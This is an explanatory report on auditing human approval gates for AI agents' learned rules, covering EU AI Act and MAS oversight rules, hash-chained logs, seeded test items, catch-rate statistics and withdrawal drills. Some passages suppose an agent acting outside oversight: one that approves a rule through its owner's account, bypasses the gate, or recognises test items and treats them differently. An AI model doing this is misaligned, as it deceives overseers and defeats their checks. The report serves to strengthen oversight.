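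The Act makes a limited distinction between advice and decisions. A system in one of the listed areas can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A credit agency with an AI scoring model therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk category by calling its scores preparatory, an argument that also failed in SCHUFA.

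Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

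Awareness is a weak remedy, because *Looks Fine to Me* found that people often don't notice a lapse of attention at the time. The new guidelines for the Duolingo proctors told them what evidence to look for, which is more specific than a warning about bias. A provider could satisfy the words of Article 14 with a paragraph in the training manual, but a regulator could reasonably reply that a system isn't "effectively" overseen if its overseers miss most errors.

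Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how accurate each reviewer is, which the requirement doesn't establish. If their errors are independent, two reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of false matches will together catch 96 per cent, but two who each catch 14 per cent will catch only 26 per cent. The gain is smaller if both reviewers are fooled by the same resemblance.

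Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, they must also identify the people who verified each match. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match, and perhaps how long each took, but not whether they would have rejected a false one.

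Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to test the overseers with known errors. The Act does require providers to test the system itself against metrics chosen in advance. Including the overseers in those tests would give a provider much better evidence that oversight is effective, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

The EU AI Act deals with changed behaviour separately from human oversight, by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is roughly a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Changes to a learning system don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment, which resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. If a recruitment agent inferred a new rule for rejecting applicants and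 adopted it, the provider would have to ask whether the first assessment had covered that rule, even if a person oversaw each rejection.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. This duty is especially relevant to self-confirming inferences.

### Financial rules on changed behaviour

Financial regulation contains something closer to a promotion gate. The EU's 2017 technical standards for algorithmic trading require a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. Another provision requires such a person to review any material change to the live trading environment, in proportion to the size of the change. The approval covers a change in the system's future behaviour, and the algorithm may then place thousands of orders without further permission.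 The standards also require firms to test their algorithms, but the approval rule doesn't require firms to measure how often the designated person refuses bad updates.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued broader guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all forms of AI, including agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) lists human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among the controls that MAS expects institutions to apply and regularly review. The first requirements, on governance and risk management, take effect on 7 October 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2028 as the effective date for the requirements on controls over a system's life cycle.

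Institutions must also keep an inventory of their AI systems that records the approved modes of use and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). If a bank approves a credit model to advise its staff and later lets it refuse applicants directly without announcing the change, the inventory could help reveal this, but only if somebody compares it with how the model is actually used.

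A separate MAS paper from July 2026 proposes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that checks each action an AI agent proposes against the agent's identity, permissions and risk limits. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, there are four possible outcomes, including that the action goes ahead automatically, goes ahead with a flag for review, or pauses, and a log records every decision. SAFR approves actions by rule, but someone still has to approve changes to the rules. The framework is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2026) stresses. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

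The October guidelines let institutions choose how to meet MAS's expectations according to their risks, so a bank also has to decide what evidence would show that its human oversight works. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, about three times the cost of running the model. Pan works for a software vendor and the figure covers only one type of agent, but a bank that spends that much on review has both a financial and a regulatory reason to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

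## How to audit a working gate

An audit of a promotion gate has to answer four questions:

- Did every change in the system's behaviour pass through the gate?
- Did the system obey each decision?
- Do the approvers tell good candidates from bad ones?
- Did promoted outputs do well afterwards, and can the company withdraw them along with everything built on them?

A good result on one audit question doesn't make up for a bad result on another. Approvers who catch 95 per cent of bad candidate rules are of little use if most new rules reach the assistant's memory without their review.

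### Tracing behaviour back to approvals

The audit should start from whatever shapes the system's behaviour today, because an auditor who starts from the list of approvals can check only changes that somebody approved. For the appointment assistant, that means listing every memory entry, standing instruction, skill, routing rule and threshold, and looking for the approval behind each. Suppose that nine of twelve items match an approval word for word, one differs from the text the owner approved, and two have no approval. An auditor who started from the ten approvals would find the altered item but miss the two unapproved ones.

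Metere proposes an automatic version of this check. It compares a fixed set of files before and after an agent runs, and requires the changes to match, one for one, the actions that the log lists as approved and carried out. A change without a log entry means that something bypassed the gate, while a logged action with no matching change means that the entry is false or the action failed silently. In 27,000 simulated runs, four fifths of which contained a planted fault, the check flagged every fault and no clean run. Metere chose faults that the check was designed to find, so this is better evidence that the check works as specified than that it would catch faults in practice.

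The check compares only the type of action and its target. An assistant approved to add one line to a file could add a different line and still pass. An auditor can detect the substitution by comparing the hash of the approved text with the hash of the text in use.

Behaviour can also change while every file stays the same, for instance when a vendor replaces the model. To catch this, the auditor can replay a fixed set of cases each month and compare the results case by case, because an average can hide changes that cancel out. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested a simulated airline's customer service agent by putting three approved prompt changes into use, one at a time, and running each on 50 tasks. Across the three, 18 outcomes went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so a quarter of the outcomes changed but the average barely moved.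 Running the unchanged agent twice altered 8 per cent of outcomes by chance, which leaves about 17 per cent due to the changes. An auditor needs the same baseline to avoid mistaking chance variation for an unapproved change.

### What each promotion should leave on record

Tracing works only if each approval left a usable record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging each approval as an event with its owner, reasons, affected systems, conditions and links to supporting documents. That covers much of what a promotion needs, but a link doesn't establish what the approver saw. If the proposal's counterexamples were behind a "show more" button, the auditor needs to know whether the approver clicked it.

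| Field | For the appointment rule | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The exact text of the rule | Whether the text in use is the text the owner approved |
| Provenance | Fourteen messages, their senders, and the model that drew the inference | Whether the sources exist and support the rule |
| Version | Version 3, with its hash | Which rule was running on a given day |
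| Evidence shown | A copy of the proposal as it appeared on the screen | Whether the owner saw the complaint about the moved lunch |
| Approver | The owner, through an account the assistant can't use | Whether the right person decided |
| Time | Opened at 16:02 on Friday, approved at 16:11 | Whether approval came before the change |
| Reasons | "Team meetings are easy to move, client meetings aren't" | Whether the owner understood the rule as written |
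| Scope | Internal meetings of up to an hour | Whether the assistant stayed within the limits |
| Expiry | 31 March | Whether the assistant went back to asking |

Refusals need the same fields, because an auditor also has to study false rejections. *VeriSkill* (2026), a system that develops skills for verifying programs, keeps every candidate revision with its test result, including those it rejected or skipped. Wang and Qi's platform also distinguishes between rejecting a change because it looks worse and declining to decide because the platform lacks a measured check or a saved copy of the old version. An auditor can then see whether candidates are failing or still waiting for a decision.

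Such records can hold a lot of private correspondence. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries, keeping the full text under stricter access controls, and recording who looks at it.

### What a hash-chained log proves

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that keeps this kind of log for training runs, deployments and approvals.

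An intact hash chain doesn't prove that a log is complete or unaltered. Someone who controls the whole log can alter entry 40 and recompute every later hash, or cut off the last ten entries and leave a valid shorter chain. To detect either, the auditor must already hold a recent hash that the log's owner can't change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures or sending hashes to an outside timestamping service.

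A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. An action that the system never logged leaves no gap in the chain, so Ojewale and colleagues call a verified timeline "complete relative to the stored log". Entries can also be false from the start, for example if the assistant approved a rule through the owner's account and the log names the owner. The order of events also does not establish cause, since a model update may have taken effect on the same night as a new rule.

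### Checking that the system obeyed

An auditor can directly test whether the system follows the gate's decisions by approving a rule in one copy, refusing it in another, and comparing how the two behave. Records from live use add cases that the tests may not cover, such as a refused idea that came back in different words or a rule that the assistant still followed after it expired.

Refusals are rare in many gates, so a random sample of decisions may contain none. If approvers accept 194 of 200 candidates, a random sample of 20 decisions has a 53 per cent chance of missing all six refusals. An auditor should therefore check every refusal and sample only the approvals.

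### Testing approvers with seeded items

Seeded test items are proposals with known right answers, placed among the real ones. Auditors use them to measure the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch, which auditors can't calculate from ordinary records.

Airports have long tested screeners this way with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

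The tests aren't always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from one European airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scenario no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

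Screeners at that airport caught 88 per cent of the test images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. If the screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only 82 per cent of the rest. The researchers still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because people who do well on them also do well on a separate certification test. But a promotion gate has to exceed a particular catch rate, about 73 per cent in the appointment example, and easy test items could make a failing gate appear to pass.

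#### Writing the items

Screeners rated 65 per cent of the images unrealistic when the airport's system placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it was in a bag. To make a test proposal for a gate realistic, an auditor could start from a real candidate and change one thing. They could take a sound rule about internal meetings and extend it to meetings with clients, remove its expiry date, or cite messages that don't support it. The wording, layout and sources then look like those of any other proposal. A rule such as "delete all meetings" would test only whether the approver reads the proposals at all.

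Somebody also has to confirm that each item is bad. In a company, two people who don't work as approvers could compare it with written policy. For a personal assistant, it has to be compared with limits the owner stated before seeing any proposal. The items should cover several kinds of error, and the audit should report results for each kind separately. In the emissions experiment, an overall average would have hidden how often people missed figures that broke the definitions.

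Every item should first pass the gate's automatic checks. In practice, the approver would never see an item that a check stops, and including one would probably inflate the catch rate.

Good items matter as much as bad ones, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends recording false alarms as well as misses. Past candidates that proved sound can serve as good items if the approver hasn't seen them before.

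#### Hiding the items and keeping them harmless

Approvers should know that the company tests them, but not when. Each test item has to arrive at a normal time through the normal queue. The company should keep the list of test items in a separate store that neither the approver nor the agent can read, because an agent that could recognise test items might learn to treat them differently.

A test item must never take effect, whatever the approver decides. After the decision, the component that commits changes can look up the item's identifier, discard the item and tell the approver the right answer. The auditor should try this process with a harmless item before using any bad ones, because a fault in it would promote a bad rule. The system should also keep refused test items out of any log the agent learns from, or the agent will learn from proposals it never made.

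Adding bad items can change approvers' performance, because people find targets more often when targets are more common. Airports use projected images partly for that reason. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines how much scattered test images help people find rare targets, and whether they also help with targets that look different from the test images. A company that fills the queue with bad items for one month and then stops will probably overestimate its approvers' usual catch rate. Testing at a low, steady rate avoids this because approvers are then tested under their normal working conditions.

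#### A proposal to inject bad updates

In *VeriPhy*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks generated videos for physical errors and learns from its past mistakes. They propose testing its human reviewers by injecting bad updates and counting those that the reviewers catch but the system's automatic test would have missed. This is the right measure because it isolates what the reviewers add. The proposal is the last phase of a research plan and has no results yet, so there is still no direct measurement of reviewers at a promotion gate.

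Xu and colleagues also worry that tired reviewers will approve everything, and suggest showing them only the updates that are borderline under the automatic test. This would save time, but no one would catch a bad update that the automatic test rates highly. Including a few of those among the injected updates would show how often they get through.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A catch rate can rise because approvers have become better at recognising bad candidates or because they refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the catch rate, F the false rejection rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. Sensitivity is

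d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and response bias, also called the criterion, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity measures how different good and bad candidates look to the approver. It is zero if the approver refuses both equally often. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the approver wants before refusing, so a negative value means a tendency to refuse.

The table uses these formulas to show what each of several approvers would gain over display-only at the appointment gate, where 5 per cent of candidates are bad. The proctors' rates come from the study of fake cheating alerts, on the assumption that every genuine alert they rejected was correct.

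| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Gain over display-only (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −2.05 |
| Catches few | 14% | 3% | 0.80 | 1.48 | −2.96 |
| Proctors, original guidelines | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 | −1.27 |
| Proctors, revised guidelines | 71% | 13% | 1.68 | 0.29 | −0.30 |
| Equally sensitive but much stricter | 92% | 39% | 1.68 | −0.56 | 0.26 |
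| Catches most | 80% | 3% | 2.72 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The revised guidelines seem to have made the proctors better at telling alerts apart and more willing to reject them. With the same sensitivity, an approver at the appointment gate could turn a loss into a gain by being stricter, because a wrong rule loses fifty times as much as a right one gains. The stricter approver would also reject 39 per cent of the good rules, which the owner would have to accept.

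The remedy for an approver who catches few bad candidates depends on the cause. A strict approver with low sensitivity needs better evidence or training, while a sensitive but lenient one may only need to be told that the harm from a bad rule far outweighs the benefit of a good one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, similarly notes that either cause can change an accuracy score, though the two have opposite implications for design.

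Automatic checks can differ in the same way. In Wang and Qi's airline tests, two checks agreed about equally well with a trusted reference, but one passed 10 per cent of the failed runs and rejected 21 per cent of the good ones, while the other passed 21 per cent of the failed runs and rejected 12 per cent of the good ones. With only 20 tasks, the difference could be chance, but a summary score would not have shown it even if it were real.

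#### Why approval rates and review times mislead

The approver in the table who catches few bad candidates would approve about 96 per cent of all candidates, and the one who catches most would approve 93 per cent. Despite the similar approval rates, the first gate loses nearly three minutes per candidate, while the second gains a third of a minute.

Review time is no better as a measure. It had almost no correlation with accuracy in the emissions experiment, and a proposal can stay open while the approver does something else. An auditor can use very short times to find approvals that can't have involved a proper review, since nobody reads fourteen messages in four seconds, but can't use longer times to show that the other approvals did.

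### How many test items are enough

Suppose an approver catches 18 of 20 bad test items, or 90 per cent. To see what this establishes, an auditor can calculate a Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed share p̂ of n items, the 95 per cent interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 18 of 20, this runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. The lower end is below the required 73 per cent, so the test doesn't establish that the gate is worth having. With the same 90 per cent score on more items, the interval narrows:

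| Bad items caught | 95 per cent interval | Establishes 73 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70 to 97% | No |
| 27 of 30 | 74 to 97% | Just |
| 90 of 100 | 83 to 94% | Yes |

An approver who is only slightly better than necessary takes far longer to test. At an observed catch rate of 80 per cent, the lower end of the interval doesn't pass 73 per cent until the test includes about 160 items.

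The false rejection rate needs an interval as well. If the approver wrongly refuses 1 of 30 good items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. At 17 per cent, the catch rate needed to beat display-only rises from 73 to 78 per cent, and catching 27 of 30 bad items wouldn't be enough to show that the gate meets it.

These intervals assume the items are independent. Twenty versions of the same bad rule, each with a different client's name, are closer to one item than to twenty. Wang and Qi ran into this problem when an automatic judge wrongly passed four runs, all from a single task. Counting runs gave an upper limit of 20 per cent on the judge's rate of wrong approvals, but counting tasks gave about 37 per cent.

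Testing also takes approvers' time. If an approver reviews ten real candidates a week and the auditor adds two test items each week, collecting 30 bad and 30 good test items takes 30 weeks. Pooling results across ten approvers shortens this to three weeks and can show whether the gate as a whole works, but it may hide one person who approves everything. The auditor should publish the pooled figure early and report each approver's own figure, with its interval, as more test items are reviewed.

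An auditor can estimate the approver's sensitivity (d′) from the same items. An approver needs a d′ of about 2.5 to catch 73 per cent of bad candidates while refusing 3 per cent of good ones. Gan and Gan calculate that, for an approver who catches half of the errors with 5 per cent false alarms, 100 bad and 100 good items give d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The 95 per cent interval is then about half a point either way, so one such test could distinguish a d′ of 1.7 from one of 2.5 but could easily miss a small decline since last year.

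#### Testing people and automatic checks separately

Approvers often work with automatic warnings, and a test with the warnings switched on can't show what they would notice without them. Gan and Gan recommend testing people both with and without the checks. Better checks can leave people with less practice. In their numerical model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for, a better automatic checker raised detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it worked. But the organisation then stopped routine practice, and when the checker first failed, its people caught only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent with the weaker checker.

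These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but Gan and Gan cite a real case that fits. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, the share of procedures in which doctors working without it found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could also explain the fall.

The automatic checks need their own test, since they can stop working without an error message. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scored training sets before the platform used them, and was supposed to give a set a lower score if a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the setup the platform was using, the model returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the set was. People had assumed that the check worked because it always returned a number. The score was constant in 9 of the 37 configurations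 Wang and Qi tried.

Wang and Qi suggest removing the information that a check is supposed to judge and seeing whether its score changes. For the appointment gate, an auditor could delete the counterexamples from a proposal and see whether the automatic risk score falls. They also recommend confirming that technical settings take effect. Their company's gateway had been silently dropping the required answer format from requests. Stating the rule as a number fixed the faulty check. When the prompt told the model to score at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the model did so in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the old wording. A check can fail again when its model, prompt or request format changes, so each change calls for a new test.

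### Checking what promoted outputs did

A rule can turn out badly even when the decision to approve it was sensible, so the audit also needs to check outcomes. Complaints are a poor measure of these, as Robodebt showed, because many people never respond to a wrong decision. The auditor should instead randomly sample the occasions when a rule took effect, including those nobody questioned, and ask the person affected. "Would you have let the assistant move this meeting?" is a better question than "Was this move all right?", because people may say yes to the second out of politeness.

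A plain random sample may include too few of the cases that matter most. If a rule moved 1,000 meetings and 50 of them involved someone senior, a sample of 60 would include only about three of those 50. Sampling 30 meetings with someone senior and 30 without gives a useful estimate of the error rate for each group. The auditor can then weight the two rates by group size to estimate the overall error rate.

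The audit should also compare each change's later benefit with the benefit its proposal promised. In Wang and Qi's airline experiment, the chosen change scored 20 percentage points higher in the selection tests than on new tasks. The gap could be due to chance and didn't appear in a second set of tasks, but a company can check its own promotions at little expense. Sampling refused candidates is also worthwhile, because if the owner later writes a refused rule by hand, the gate was probably wrong to reject it.

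#### Withdrawal drills

Wang and Qi tested two ways of undoing a prompt change. When they restored the saved prompt, the agent's results matched the original agent's on 95 per cent of tasks, which was also how often two runs of the original matched each other. They then had a model write the reversal without seeing the old prompt. The three attempts matched the original on 75, 83 and 90 per cent of tasks, compared with 98 per cent for two runs of the original. An audit should therefore confirm that the old version still exists and that somebody can restore it.

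Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing outputs built on the promoted one, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. They note that one working route is enough to demonstrate an attack, while recovery must cover every place where the withdrawn material could become active again.

An auditor can use a drill on a copy of the system to test whether withdrawing a rule also removes its effects on the assistant's behaviour. The auditor picks a promoted rule, lists everything the records show was derived from it, and withdraws the rule and everything on the list. The background memory process then runs as usual, and the auditor creates a calendar clash that the rule would have covered. If the assistant moves the meeting without asking, some trace of the rule is still in the system. The drill can't undo what the rule has already done, so the company also needs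 a list of completed actions and a way to tell the people affected.

### Who should carry out the audit

The team that builds a gate usually wants it to pass. If the same team writes the test items, keeps the log and calculates the results, it can get a good score without dishonesty, by choosing items that seem fair to people who know the system. Someone outside the team should choose the items, hold the list and a recent hash of the log, and examine the system's memory directly instead of relying on an export. One Robodebt official misled the Ombudsman during his investigation, and an auditor who depends on the audited party for information runs the same risk.

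An auditor of a promotion gate should ask for any missing results, since the approvers without results may be the ones who do badly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found such gaps at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. TSA required every airport to send its threat image results to a national database. GAO's *Aviation Security* counts the airports that reported no results in fiscal years 2009 to 2014. According to GAO, some airports failed to submit complete results in every year it examined, which limited TSA's ability to use the results to improve training. GAO also told Congress that TSA could not fully evaluate its screeners from the tests. TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

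Ojewale and colleagues warn that internal audit trails shift accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies themselves, and ask who controls access to the logs. A small company that can't pay for an outside audit every quarter could still have another department hold the test list and let an outsider repeat part of the test each year. The owner of a personal assistant can't audit its gate alone, so the vendor would have to test the gate on a panel of volunteers and publish the method and results.

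### When to suspend promotion

An audit needs consequences agreed in advance. Wang and Qi's platform lets a change take effect without human approval only if someone has measured the automatic check and the old version still exists. A missing measurement counts as a failure. The same principle suits gates with human approvers, where candidates would stay display-only until a test shows that the approvers catch enough bad ones.

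One bad month is a poor reason to suspend an approver. Suppose each approver is tested on ten bad items a month and has to catch at least 73 per cent, which means eight. Someone whose true catch rate is 85 per cent would fail in about 18 per cent of months, while someone who catches only 60 per cent would pass in about 17 per cent. Testing on 30 items gives clearer limits. Using the Wilson interval, a score of 27 or more establishes that the approver meets the required rate, a score of 17 or fewer shows that they fall short, and a score from 18 to 26 means more test items are needed.

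| Finding | What to suspend | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed without an approval | Promotion by the route the change took | The company has closed the route and reviewed everything that came through it |
| A refused candidate or a test item took effect | All promotion | The change is gone and the gate passes paired tests again |
| An approver caught 17 or fewer of 30 bad items | That approver's authority | The approver has retrained and passed with new items |
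| An automatic check ignores what it should judge, or has changed since its last test | Promotions that depend on it | The check has passed a new test |
| A withdrawn rule came back | Promotion of that type of output | A new drill succeeds |
| The log has a break or missing entries | All promotion | The auditor has rebuilt the record from other sources |

During a suspension, new candidates should return to display-only, but any promoted rule that restrains the system should stay in place. If an approver fails, someone else also has to review that person's recent approvals. The approver's return to work could be modelled on nuclear regulation in the United States, where a licensed reactor operator who hasn't worked enough recent shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised duty before resuming, as Gan and Gan describe. For an approver, this could mean that a second person confirms each decision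 until the new test results are in.

The auditor should be able to order a suspension without the agreement of the team that runs the gate. The company has to set the required catch rate before the first test, because a team that has just scored 60 per cent has an incentive to argue that 55 is enough.
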